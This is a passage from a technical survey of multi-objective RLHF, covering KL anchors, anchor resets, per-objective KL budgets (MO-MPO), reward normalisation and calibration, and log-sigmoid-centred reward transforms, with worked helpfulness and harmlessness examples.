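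The theorem assumes one shared reward, but it extends directly to objectives with different anchors. Suppose objective k has its own anchor π_k and coefficient β_k, and the developer maximises Σ w_k (E[r_k] − β_k KL(π ‖ π_k)). The overall coefficient is then β = Σ w_k β_k, and anchor k has the share α_k = w_k β_k/β. Raising w_k therefore puts more weight on both the reward r_k and the KL penalty for moving away from π_k.

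Suppose helpfulness uses the anchor that refuses 2% of the time and harmlessness uses the one that refuses 50% of the time. If the reward weights are equal but helpfulness has three times the KL coefficient, its anchor gets a share of 0.75 and the combined anchor refuses only 5% of the time. Ghari and colleagues also put a KL term inside each objective, but they use the same reference policy and coefficient throughout, so the terms add up to a single ordinary penalty.

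The opposite direction, *forward KL*, averages over the reference policies' responses instead of the trained policy's. Its combined anchor is the ordinary average of the reference policies, which covers every response that at least one of them can produce. This makes it the safer choice for a developer who wants to keep a behaviour that only one reference policy has, such as refusing. However, the rewards enter through a different formula, so the previous section's results on spread no longer apply.

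### Moving the anchor during training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the anchor can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint instead of the SFT policy. Some methods replace the anchor repeatedly within a single run.

Suppose training reaches the optimum, π₁ ∝ π_SFT · exp(R/β), and the developer then trains again with π₁ as the new anchor. The second optimum is proportional to π₁ · exp(R/β), and therefore to π_SFT · exp(2R/β). In general, i rounds of training give the same optimum as one round with the coefficient β/i, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also shows. The ratio between the objectives' weights stays the same, but the original anchor has less influence after each round. In the refusal example, starting from the 2% anchor gives refusal rates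 of 13%, 53% and 89% after one, two and three rounds, as in the table above.

When the rewards change between rounds, the choice of anchor determines whether the first objective still affects the final policy. If the developer trains for helpfulness, resets the anchor to the resulting policy and then trains for harmlessness, the optimum is π_SFT · exp((r_help + r_harm)/β), the same as for an equally weighted sum of the two rewards. If the anchor stays at the SFT policy, the second optimum is π_SFT · exp(r_harm/β), which doesn't depend on the helpfulness training, although some of its effect can remain in practice if training stops early. If the anchor is reset and the rounds use different coefficients, β₁ and β₂, helpfulness has a weight of β₂/β₁ relative to harmlessness. A second-round coefficient ten times smaller than the first therefore gives helpfulness a tenth of the weight of harmlessness,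 even though the second round's objective includes no explicit weight for it.

In practice, resets can produce gains that a smaller β does not. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. A 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed anchor and 78% of the time with resets. No value of β they tried with the fixed anchor matched this. They attribute the largest gain to a side effect of long training between resets, which settles in regions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward and where the reward model was more accurate. One of the four models showed no benefit, and on a broader instruction-following task resets did better than a fixed anchor at one model size and worse at two.

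*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a moving anchor to DPO and two similar methods. Its "hard" update copies the current policy into the anchor every τ steps. Its "soft" update moves the anchor's parameters a fraction α of the way to the current policy's at every step. With Llama 3 8B, the hard update raised DPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.2 to 27.7. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and with one 6.9-billion-parameter model, the soft update's responses lost to ordinary DPO's more often than they won.

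Of the single-signal studies, this experiment comes closest to addressing the question of balance, because GPT-4 also scored the responses to 150 provocative prompts separately for helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and other qualities. With well-chosen settings, the moving anchor improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. The average score was higher than with a fixed anchor at the same KL from the original SFT policy, so the improvement did not come only from moving further from that policy. But the training data had one preference label per pair, so the experiment could not test whether changing the weights would change the balance. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a version of DPO with a moving anchor on summarisation and found almost no benefit. They suspect that resets mainly protect against errors in a separate reward model, which DPO does not have.

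In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) maximise preference on one objective while keeping the others above set levels. At regular intervals, they replace the anchor with a slightly older copy of the current policy. They report more stable training and steadier progress on all objectives. But they reset the required levels at the same moments, so a shift in the balance between objectives could come from either change.

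Long training runs give another reason to move the anchor. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so it periodically replaced the anchor with a recent snapshot and restarted the optimiser. This restores the balance between the rewards as a group and the penalty, but it doesn't correct an imbalance among the rewards. By the argument above, it lets training carry any such imbalance further.

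### Training without an anchor

Several recent teams, including those behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the KL term for tasks with checkable answers. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the reasons for dropping it apply mostly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and retains the KL term for stability.

Some methods remove the reference policy but still reward randomness. Liu and colleagues show that replacing DPO's β log(π/π_ref) with β log π is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(R/β), as if the anchor gave every possible text the same probability. Such an anchor should favour length, because there are many more long texts than short ones. In their experiment, the average response grew from 205 tokens before training to 745, compared with 359 under ordinary DPO. The score was also lower, at 12.84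 against 16.25 for ordinary DPO. An SFT anchor limits changes in many such properties without any reward for them.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested the same objective in online reinforcement learning. Its stability varied unpredictably with model size. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained more stably than one with 2.8 billion, though each result came from a single run. Training with a KL anchor remained stable.

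Ackermann and colleagues ran the most relevant test for multi-objective training, though it was small. They trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for the required format. Without any penalty, a 0.5-billion-parameter model focused too much on the format reward, which was easier to earn. Adding a KL penalty lowered accuracy from 52% to 44%, while using a penalty on the size of the gradient instead gave 56% and slightly worse formatting. A single KL penalty restrains the whole policy, so it can hold back an objective the model learns slowly as well as the one it learns quickly and focuses on too much.

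### A separate KL budget for each objective

In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) give each objective its own limit on how far it may move the policy. They designed the method, MO-MPO, for robots, where task rewards, energy use and contact forces have different units. Its anchor is always the most recent policy, π_old. Each iteration has three steps.

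1. Estimate a separate value Q_k(s, a) for each objective: the total future reward on objective k after taking action a in situation s and then following π_old. For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, Q_k(s, a) is just r_k(x, y).

2. For each objective, find the target distribution q_k that raises the average of Q_k as much as possible while its KL divergence from π_old, averaged over situations, stays within a budget ε_k. The solution has the familiar form q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k). The developer chooses ε_k, and the algorithm finds the temperature η_k by minimising η ε_k + η · E_s[log E_{a∼π_old}[exp(Q_k(s, a)/η)]] over η.

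3. Fit one policy to all the targets by maximising Σ_k E[log π(a|s)], where the actions in term k come from q_k. A further KL limit keeps the new policy near π_old. Without that limit, and with a flexible enough policy, the best fit is the plain average of the targets.

The second step removes the effect of reward scale. Multiplying Q_k by 20 also multiplies the minimising temperature η_k by 20, so Q_k/η_k and the target stay the same. Adding a constant to Q_k doesn't change the target either, just as it wouldn't in a weighted sum.

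For Gaussian rewards, the previous section's formula gives the size of the move. A budget of ε_k raises objective k by √(2ε_k) standard deviations under its own target, whatever its scale. The target for another objective j changes it by ρ_kj √(2ε_j). If the fitted policy is the average of K targets, then

standardised gain of r_k = (1/K) · (√(2ε_k) + Σ_{j≠k} ρ_kj √(2ε_j)).

Apart from the constant in front, this is the earlier approximation for the weighted sum with w_k σ_k replaced by √(2ε_k). Two uncorrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5 therefore gain equally under equal budgets, whereas they gained in a ratio of one to five under equal weights. At ε = 0.01, each target moves by 0.14 standard deviations and the fitted policy gains 0.07 on each objective.

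A target moves in proportion to the square root of its budget, so a budget five times as large moves it only 2.2 times as far, and a 70-to-30 split between uncorrelated objectives needs budgets in a ratio of about 5.4 to 1. Correlation also matters. With budgets of 0.002 and 0.01, the first objective falls if its correlation with the second is below −0.45.

Ignoring scale is a disadvantage when the scale carries information. If nearly every response already satisfies an objective and its scores differ only by noise, η_k shrinks until the noise uses up the budget. The developer then has to notice and lower ε_k. The budgets also limit how far the policy moves in each iteration, not its total distance from the first policy, so a language model trained this way would have no fixed anchor to preserve qualities that no reward measures.

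Abdolmaleki and colleagues used several rewards in every experiment and mainly compared MO-MPO with the same algorithm applied to a weighted sum of the rewards. In the simplest experiment, an agent chose among three actions: the best one for each of two objectives, and a compromise. Both methods chose as intended when the rewards had similar scales. After the first reward was multiplied by 20, the weighted-sum method chose the best action for the first objective even when that reward had a weight of 0.1 and the other had 0.9, while MO-MPO's choices did not change.

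MO-MPO and the weighted sum were each used to train a simulated humanoid to run fast while using little energy. Policies were trained with many different settings for each method, and the range of good trade-offs was measured by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy matches or beats. MO-MPO scored 5.9 million and the weighted sum 5.0 million. When the energy penalty was multiplied by ten, MO-MPO scored 69 million and the weighted sum 26 million, and none of the weighted-sum policies ran well after the change. A developer who knew about the factor of ten could have divided the penalty's weight by ten, so this result is about robustness to an unknown scale.

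Separate budgets gave little advantage when the objectives agreed. The two methods tied when a robot hand had to touch, lift and turn a peg. On a task of imitating human movement, with five mostly compatible objectives, the weighted sum had the higher hypervolume, partly because some of its policies put far too much or too little emphasis on one objective. When a real robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, the weighted sum at first learned either to insert the peg or to keep the forces low, while MO-MPO improved on both from the start. That comparison used one training run per setting, and none of the experiments involved a language model.

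## Normalising rewards with fixed statistics from the SFT policy

MO-MPO handles unequal reward scales with a new training algorithm. An older, simpler method keeps the weighted sum and rescales the rewards before training starts. The developer samples responses from the SFT policy, scores them with each reward model, and records the mean μ_k and standard deviation s_k of each model's scores. The developer then replaces each reward r_k in the sum with its *z-score*, (r_k − μ_k)/s_k, which has mean 0 and variance 1 over the sampled responses.

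### From one reward model to several

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a given style or to summarise text. They normalised a single reward model using the mean and variance of its scores on samples from the initial policy, which was also the KL anchor. They wanted to keep the scale consistent across training. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels arrived, each time from a random output layer, and a change of scale between versions would have acted like a change in the KL coefficient β.

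Their code stores the correction as a gain of 1/s and a bias of −μ/s. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the 2019 work, the code applies this correction both before and after reward-model training. The common scale also made the size of a formatting penalty clear. A continuation without a full stop in the right place received a fixed reward of −1, which was one standard deviation below the average sample. With an unnormalised reward model, −1 could have been a harsh penalty or a good score.

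A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted rewards so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had a mean score of 0, but reported no division by a standard deviation. Rafailov and colleagues write that earlier work set the mean to zero "for all x", which suggests a separate mean for each prompt, but the 2019 and 2020 papers both describe one mean for the whole dataset. Neither a per-prompt shift nor a dataset-wide one changes the optimal policy.

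With several rewards, dividing each by its standard deviation matters more than subtracting an offset. *MPO* reports that some multi-objective methods, including *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), z-score each reward, while others subtract the lowest score for the prompt. *MPO* itself subtracts β log E_ref[exp(r_k/β)]. These last two methods only shift each reward by a constant for each prompt, which matters for *MPO*'s max-min objective of raising the lowest of several rewards, but not for a weighted sum.

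*Quark Medical Alignment* also z-scores its rewards and freezes the means and standard deviations before training. The alternative is to recompute them from each training batch, as *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes. *Quark Medical Alignment* argues that the policy changes so fast early in training that batch statistics would vary widely and make the updates oscillate.

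An answer in the forum thread *Reward Model reward value range* lists settings in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, that z-score rewards, clip extreme ones or centre a reward model's output (the names may change between versions). Developers with several reward models need to normalise each reward separately before adding them together. PPO works with one score per response, and normalising that score rescales the whole sum, which has the same effect as changing β and leaves the balance between objectives unchanged.

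### The standard deviation as a weight

The sum of z-scores can be rewritten as

Σ w_k (r_k − μ_k)/s_k = Σ (w_k/s_k) r_k − Σ w_k μ_k/s_k.

Subtracting the means only shifts the total reward by a constant, so z-scoring is the same as training on the raw rewards with weights w_k/s_k, where s_k is the standard deviation of reward k under the reference policy. If the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and no variation between prompts, then equal w_k give helpfulness five times the raw weight of harmlessness. This evens out the two rewards' gains, measured in standard deviations.

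Suppose a developer switches to an SFT policy trained on more refusals, and the standard deviation of the harmlessness reward falls from 2 to 0.5 while that of helpfulness stays at 1. With nominal weights of 0.5 each, the effective weight on harmlessness rises from 0.25 to 1. One point of harmlessness used to be worth half a point of helpfulness and is now worth two, although the reward models and nominal weights are unchanged. A developer who uses the weights to set exchange rates between the rewards should keep the old s_k when the SFT policy changes. Recomputing it makes sense if the aim is a particular split of the gains between objectives.

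Other divisors avoid the dependence on spread but have different problems. The forum answer suggests finding the number T for which σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/T) best predicts labellers' choices in held-out comparisons, then dividing the reward by T. This puts every reward in units of log odds, whatever the reference policy, but it gives larger scales to rewards on which labellers agree more, and agreement is a poor guide to how much an objective matters. *MORAL* (2022), a method that learns rewards from demonstrations, divides each reward by the absolute average return of a policy trained on it. Like the coefficient of variation in *SAW*, that divisor changes if we add a constant to every score, so it would be a bad choice for Bradley–Terry scores, which are defined only up to an added constant.

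### Pooled and within-prompt spread

The usual recipe computes one standard deviation over all the sampled responses to all prompts. This *pooled* spread mixes two kinds of variation:

s_k² = σ_k² + b_k².

Here σ_k² is the within-prompt variance averaged over prompts, and b_k is the standard deviation of the mean score across prompts. Only σ_k contributes to a reward's influence, which is w_k σ_k/s_k after pooled z-scoring.

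The table shows gains, in standard deviations, for two uncorrelated Gaussian rewards with equal weights at a KL divergence of 2 nats. The two rewards have the same spread within each prompt, but average harmlessness varies between prompts.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within-prompt spread | 1 | 1 |
| Between-prompt spread | 0 | 3 |
| Pooled spread | 1 | 3.16 |
| Within-prompt spread after z-scoring | 1 | 0.32 |
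| Gain with raw rewards | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Gain after pooled z-scoring | 1.91 | 0.60 |

In this case, normalisation creates the dominance it was meant to prevent. The between-prompt spread may come entirely from arbitrary offsets. In the earlier example of harmlessness scores for a tax question and a medicines question, the within-prompt spread is 1 and the pooled spread is 21.5, so pooled z-scoring would cut that reward's influence by more than 95%.

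The fix takes little compute. The developer samples two responses per prompt from the SFT policy, halves the squared difference between their scores, averages the result over many prompts and uses the square root of that average as the divisor. Each prompt's offset cancels in the difference, so the divisor reflects only how much scores vary between responses to the same prompt. With one response per prompt, the developer can't separate this variation from the variation between prompts.

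### Replacing scores with quantiles

A standard deviation is also sensitive to rare extreme scores. If 99% of a reward's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% are all −50, the overall standard deviation is 5.1. Z-scoring then shrinks the differences among ordinary responses to about a fifth of their original size. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version of this normalisation that subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The outliers hardly affect this divisor, which is about 1.35 here, but after scaling they are still about 37 units below the other scores.

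Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, discard the distances altogether and keep only the ranking. Their *calibrated reward* is

C_k(x, y) = P(r_k(x, z) < r_k(x, y)) + ½ P(r_k(x, z) = r_k(x, y)),

where z is a response that the reference policy draws for the same prompt. A response that beats 80% of reference responses scores 0.8. Any change to the reward model that preserves its ranking for each prompt leaves C_k the same.

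If there are no ties, the reference responses' calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.29, for any reward model. The mean therefore no longer varies between prompts, and equal weights give every objective equal influence at the start of training. The weights are also easier to interpret, because a policy's average calibrated reward is its win rate against the reference policy under the reward model. A weighted sum of these averages is a weighted average of win rates.

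Limiting outliers can greatly change the result of training. In the earlier flattery example, the optimal policy flattered 97% of the time because 1% of reference responses scored 8. Calibration turns 8 into 0.995, −1 into 0.045 and 0 into 0.54. If β is the same multiple of the reward's standard deviation as before, the optimal policy flatters 13% of the time.

But calibration also discards the size of reward differences, even where it matters. If 5% of reference responses to a prompt are harmful, they all score between 0 and 0.05. The scores of a slightly careless answer and a dangerous one then differ by no more than those of two ordinary answers at the 50th and 55th percentiles.

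Balashankar and colleagues also allow the calibrated reward C to be transformed further, which can restore some of this. Their best choice for harmlessness was −exp(−10C), which makes a small difference in C at the bottom of its range count about 148 times as much as the same difference in the middle. They chose it to protect against an attacker who samples several responses and keeps the worst, and it improved the win rate in that setting by up to 5% over the best competing method. In a weighted sum, it would make harmlessness matter most for the least harmless responses to each prompt.

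Pass/fail rewards behave differently because of ties. If the reference policy passes with probability p, calibration gives a pass a score of 1 − p/2 and a failure a score of (1 − p)/2. The difference is always one half, so calibration halves a pass/fail reward whatever the value of p. By contrast, when all prompts have the same pass rate, z-scoring puts a pass 2 units above a failure at a pass rate of 50% and 10 units above it at 99%.

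To estimate C_k, Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 reference responses for each training prompt. Their error bound implies a 95% chance that every estimate for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true value. Keeping the error below 0.05 with the same confidence would take about 740 samples per prompt.

They trained PaLM 2 models on helpfulness, harmlessness and Reddit summaries, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. For a given KL, calibration gave higher win rates than the competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar ones on summaries. Each run used a single reward, so the evidence that calibration balances objectives is still theoretical. In another test, they added a telltale phrase to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data and to the rejected ones in the test data. The calibrated reward models stayed more accurate. This is puzzling because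 exact calibration can't change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so the benefit presumably came from how they built the calibrated models.

### Centring a reward model while training it

Developers can also control a reward model's average score during its own training. *Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

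λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

The zero point depends on the preferred and rejected responses in the batch, which come from the comparison data, and not on the SFT policy. Hong and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes the reward model's internal representations vary too much in size, which produces extreme scores on unfamiliar text.

Differentiating the penalty shows that it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, in proportion to the batch average. This differs from the paper's description, in which the penalty restrains each score in proportion to its own size. The penalty can still reduce spread. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, it equals λ times the sum of the squared overall mean and 1/B times the variance of the pairs' average scores. It therefore discourages differences between pairs, including those between prompts, but does not affect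 the gap within each pair. With a batch of one pair, it becomes the pairwise centring that some reward ensembles use.

With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and λ = 0.01, accuracy on the subtlest comparisons in RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easiest comparisons fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues care more about the subtle comparisons because, according to RM-Bench's creators, these best predict how well a policy trained on the reward model will perform. For policy training, Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.001. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 9.02 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, against 8.41 with the ordinary reward model, and its responses were 39% shorter. The gain in score is small, but the shorter responses suggest that the policy was exploiting length less.

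None of this puts two reward models on the same scale. The penalty could make pooled z-scoring less misleading by reducing the spread between prompts, but Hong and colleagues did not test the penalty with several rewards.

### When the reference statistics stop fitting

Fixed statistics describe the reference policy, but training moves the policy away from it. This does no harm for Gaussian rewards, because the optimal policy keeps the same variances, but the spread of a pass/fail reward changes with its pass rate. Suppose one objective rises from a pass rate of 5% to 50% on every prompt and another from 50% to 95%. Both start with a normalised spread of 1, but after training the first has a spread of 2.3 and the second 0.44, so at equal weights the first has about five times the influence. The effective weights w_k/s_k and the optimal policy have not changed, but the objectives no longer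 have the equal influence that the developer wanted from normalisation.

Quantiles have a sharper limit because every response that beats all 100 reference samples scores 1. Once most of the trained policy's responses do so, training can't distinguish between them on that objective.

The scores also become less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a reward model trained on the initial policy's samples may misjudge those of a very different policy. In 71% of summarisation comparisons, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels to one whose reward model had seen only the initial policy's samples. Fresh labels made little difference on the simpler style tasks. Similarly, when Hong and colleagues tested a reward model on text from unfamiliar language models, its agreement with the rankings of the model they treated as correct fell from 0.705 to 0.587. Updating the mean and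 standard deviation can't correct such errors because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

A reference policy that barely varies on an objective causes problems from the first training step. Suppose almost every response to ordinary prompts is harmless and the harmlessness scores differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Z-scoring multiplies this noise by ten and gives it as much influence as helpfulness. With a KL budget of 2 nats, helpfulness then gains 1.41 standard deviations instead of 2, and the rest of the budget is used to raise a meaningless score.

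When the variation is real but rare, the divisor depends heavily on which responses happen to be sampled. With a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 200 responses contains no failures 13% of the time, and s_k is then zero. One failure gives a standard deviation of 0.07 and four give 0.14, so two developers following the same procedure could end up with effective weights that differ by a factor of two. Larger samples help, and so does a minimum value for s_k. The minimum limits how far normalisation can raise a weight, but the developer has to choose it separately for each reward, in that reward's units.

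## Measuring each reward against reference responses to the same prompt

Z-scoring rescales a reward by the same factor everywhere, so one more point of harmlessness counts as much for a response that is already very harmless as for a dangerous one. To change this, a developer can score one or more reference responses to the same prompt and use the score, or a quantile of the scores, as the *reference reward* r_k^ref(x). Subtracting it from a new response's reward removes the offset C(x), which would otherwise change the effect of a nonlinear transformation. A nonlinear transformation of the difference can then reduce an objective's influence once a response scores above the reference reward.

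### A formula for being good on every objective

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive a transformation of this kind from a definition of success. They call a response good on objective k if a labeller would prefer it, on that objective, to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is

P(good on k | x, y) = σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k^ref(x)).

With one objective, the goal is for the trained policy to write what the reference policy would write if we kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y). Raising P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β controls how strict the selection is. At β = 0.1, for example, the result is the same as keeping only responses that ten independent labellers all judged good. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of weight β gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u/β), so the two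 policies match when u = log P(good | x, y).

With several objectives, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. The reward models give a probability for each objective separately, which isn't enough to work out the probability of succeeding on all of them together. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on different objectives are independent. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

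u(x, y) = Σ log σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k^ref(x)).

They call this the *log-sigmoid-centred* (LSC) transformation.

Helpful responses can be more harmful on average without violating the assumption, because it concerns only how labellers judge one fixed response. But it can fail when labellers interpret the same prompt differently. Suppose a prompt asks how to pick a lock. Half the labellers imagine a locked-out homeowner and judge a response good on both objectives, while the other half imagine a burglar and judge it good on neither. The true probability of success on both is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

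Wang and colleagues use two responses to compare the transformation with a plain sum of rewards. The first beats its reference with probability 0.9 on both objectives, and the second with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The plain sum of raw rewards scores them equally. With the transformation and β = 1, the optimal policy favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8.

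### The reference reward as a weight

The slope of log σ(r_k − r_k^ref) with respect to r_k is σ(r_k^ref − r_k). For small changes to a response, the transformed sum therefore behaves like a weighted sum with weight σ(r_k^ref − r_k) on objective k. If a response scores 2 points above the helpfulness reference and 1 point below the harmlessness reference, the weights are σ(−2) = 0.12 for helpfulness and σ(1) = 0.73 for harmlessness. A small gain in harmlessness then raises the sum about six times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. If the helpfulness reference were 2 points higher, the helpfulness weight for the same response would be 0.5.

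Raising an objective's reference reward therefore shifts effort toward that objective. Wang and colleagues use reference rewards instead of explicit weights, which they think have no clear interpretation in this sum. The slope is 0.5 when a response's reward equals the reference, and it can't exceed 1, so raising the reference from that point can at most double the objective's weight for that response. Lowering the reference can bring the weight close to zero. If every reference is very high, all the slopes are near 1 and the method reduces to a plain sum.

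For Gaussian rewards, the earlier approximation for the standardised gain under a heavy KL penalty still holds if we replace each weight w_k with the transformation's average slope over the reference policy's responses. When the reference reward is the median, this average is exactly 0.5, whatever the spread. Median references therefore give the rewards the same balance at the start of training as equal weights would, so a reward with five times the spread still has five times the influence.

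The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness changes as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The table gives gains, in standard deviations, for uncorrelated Gaussian rewards with spreads of 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, using the median as the reference for both. The plain sum weights the rewards equally, with its coefficient chosen to give the same KL divergence.

| β for the transformed sum | KL divergence reached | Plain sum (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Transformed sum (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
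| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 nats | +0.20, +1.02 | +0.41, +0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 nats | +0.45, +2.23 | +1.71, +1.14 |

In the second row, the objective with the smaller spread gains more. Harmlessness has risen 5.7 points above its median, where its slope is only 0.003, while helpfulness has risen 1.7 points and still has a slope of 0.15. The transformation measures progress in points of log odds past the reference, so a reward with a large spread saturates after fewer standard deviations.

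That is reasonable if the scores are log odds. If the harmlessness model is overconfident and its scores are five times too large, a response scoring 5 points above the reference would beat it 73% of the time, not 99%, and the harmlessness reward would saturate too early. Subtracting a reference reward doesn't correct the scale.

### Tests with helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used the small PaLM 2-XXS model as the policy and two T5 models with 220 million parameters each as the reward models. Their data were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They scored 64 SFT responses per prompt and trained two further models to predict the mean and standard deviation of those scores from the prompt. By assuming the scores followed a Gaussian distribution, they could estimate any quantile from these two predictions. For instance, the 75th percentile is about 0.7 standard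 deviations above the mean.

They wanted a reference that was good, achievable for the policy, and within the range where the reward model is reliable. They used the 85th percentile of the SFT scores when training for helpfulness alone, and canned refusals when training for harmlessness alone.

With both objectives, they chose lower references because the conflict between the objectives already keeps the policy from saturating either one too soon. In the simpler of two experiments, they drew up to 191 SFT responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The best plain weighted sum had equal weights, so they set both references to the SFT median. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the best plain weighted sum gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, and they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. This closely matches the 0.6 to 0.4 weighting when rewards are widely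 spread, because the average slope at the 75th percentile approaches 0.75 as the spread grows, compared with 0.5 at the median. For a reward with a spread of 1, the average slope at the 75th percentile is about 0.64, equivalent to weights of 0.56 and 0.44.

On single objectives, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence tested, according to both a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger T5 reward model. Policies trained on the transformed reward had fewer very low or very high scores. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, both of which the reward models overrate.

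A response counted as a win if it beat the SFT median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In both experiments, policies trained on the transformed sum won more often than those trained on the plain sum at all KL levels. They did so even when the policy had hardly moved from the SFT model and had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the transformation's preference for balanced responses. At high KL, results with the plain sum deteriorated. Training pushed harmlessness scores very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and the policy then exploited the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep its helpfulness scores up.

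The comparison is somewhat biased toward the transformation, because winning on both objectives is very close to what the formula maximises, and the larger T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. The competing weighted sums used raw rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the transformation would beat a weighted sum of rewards rescaled to have equal within-prompt spreads.

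Wang and colleagues also tried the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference reward, on helpfulness alone. This gave worse results than the raw reward, while subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

### Contrastive rewards and the puzzle of a useful offset

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, report the opposite result for subtraction alone. Their *contrastive reward* is a response's score minus the average score of up to five SFT responses to the same prompt, sampled before training. It is linear in the original reward, so it has the same optimal policy, but their Llama 7B models did better with it than with ordinary PPO.

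The size of the improvement is uncertain. With UltraRM, a public reward model, as the judge, the new responses beat ordinary PPO's on 74% of summarisation prompts, 54% of prompts from Anthropic's data and 52% of prompts from a safety dataset. The last two figures come from 500 prompts each, so the 52% could easily be chance and the 54% is borderline. With a second reward model, PairRM, as the judge, the win rate was 76 to 77% on all three datasets. But the new policy also beat PPO more often than it beat the SFT policy under PairRM, which suggests that the PPO models in the comparison were poor. Human annotators, who decided the cases where GPT-4 gave no consistent verdict, also favoured contrastive rewards.

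Shen and colleagues explain the benefit with a theorem about rewards of 0 or 1. If the reward model passes a bad response with probability c₀ and fails a good one with probability c₁, the expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁. They conclude that the method gives less influence to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But the expected raw reward contains the same factor. A good response passes with probability 1 − c₁ and a bad one with probability c₀, so their average raw rewards also differ by 1 − c₀ − c₁.

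Subtracting the average reference score more plausibly helps by reducing noise in training. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward, and measures each response against that prediction. If scores are offset by a different amount on each prompt, the critic has to learn every offset, and subtracting the average removes much of the offset beforehand. On helpfulness prompts, the margin over PPO grew from 3 percentage points with one reference response per prompt to 15 with three and 18 with five. Five responses give a less noisy estimate of the prompt's usual score than one does, though the optimal policy is the same with either estimate. The margin showed no such trend on harmlessness prompts.

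Shen and colleagues also changed the scale of the reward. The PPO implementation they started from divides rewards by their running standard deviation. They removed this division after finding that the deviation kept growing during training and shrank the rewards. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by the running average of the raw reward divided by the running average of the contrastive reward. If those averages are 6 and 0.5, the multiplier is 12, which has the same effect as dividing β by 12.

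This multiplier depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every raw score would raise the multiplier from 12 to 32 without changing any preference. The reported gains may therefore come partly from a weaker KL penalty. Giving each of several rewards its own multiplier of this kind would also change their relative weights.

### One threshold for all prompts

A transformation without a reference reward for each prompt takes less computation, but its effect depends on the arbitrary offsets. In the earlier example, the harmlessness scores were 3 and 1 for two tax answers, and −40 and −42 for two answers about medicines, so both pairs differ by 2 points. Applying the log-sigmoid directly to these scores shrinks the first difference to 0.26 but leaves the second at 2, so harmlessness counts more than seven times as much on the medicines prompt. This is probably why the log-sigmoid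 did worse by itself in Wang and colleagues' test. With several rewards, it would also change the balance between objectives from prompt to prompt.

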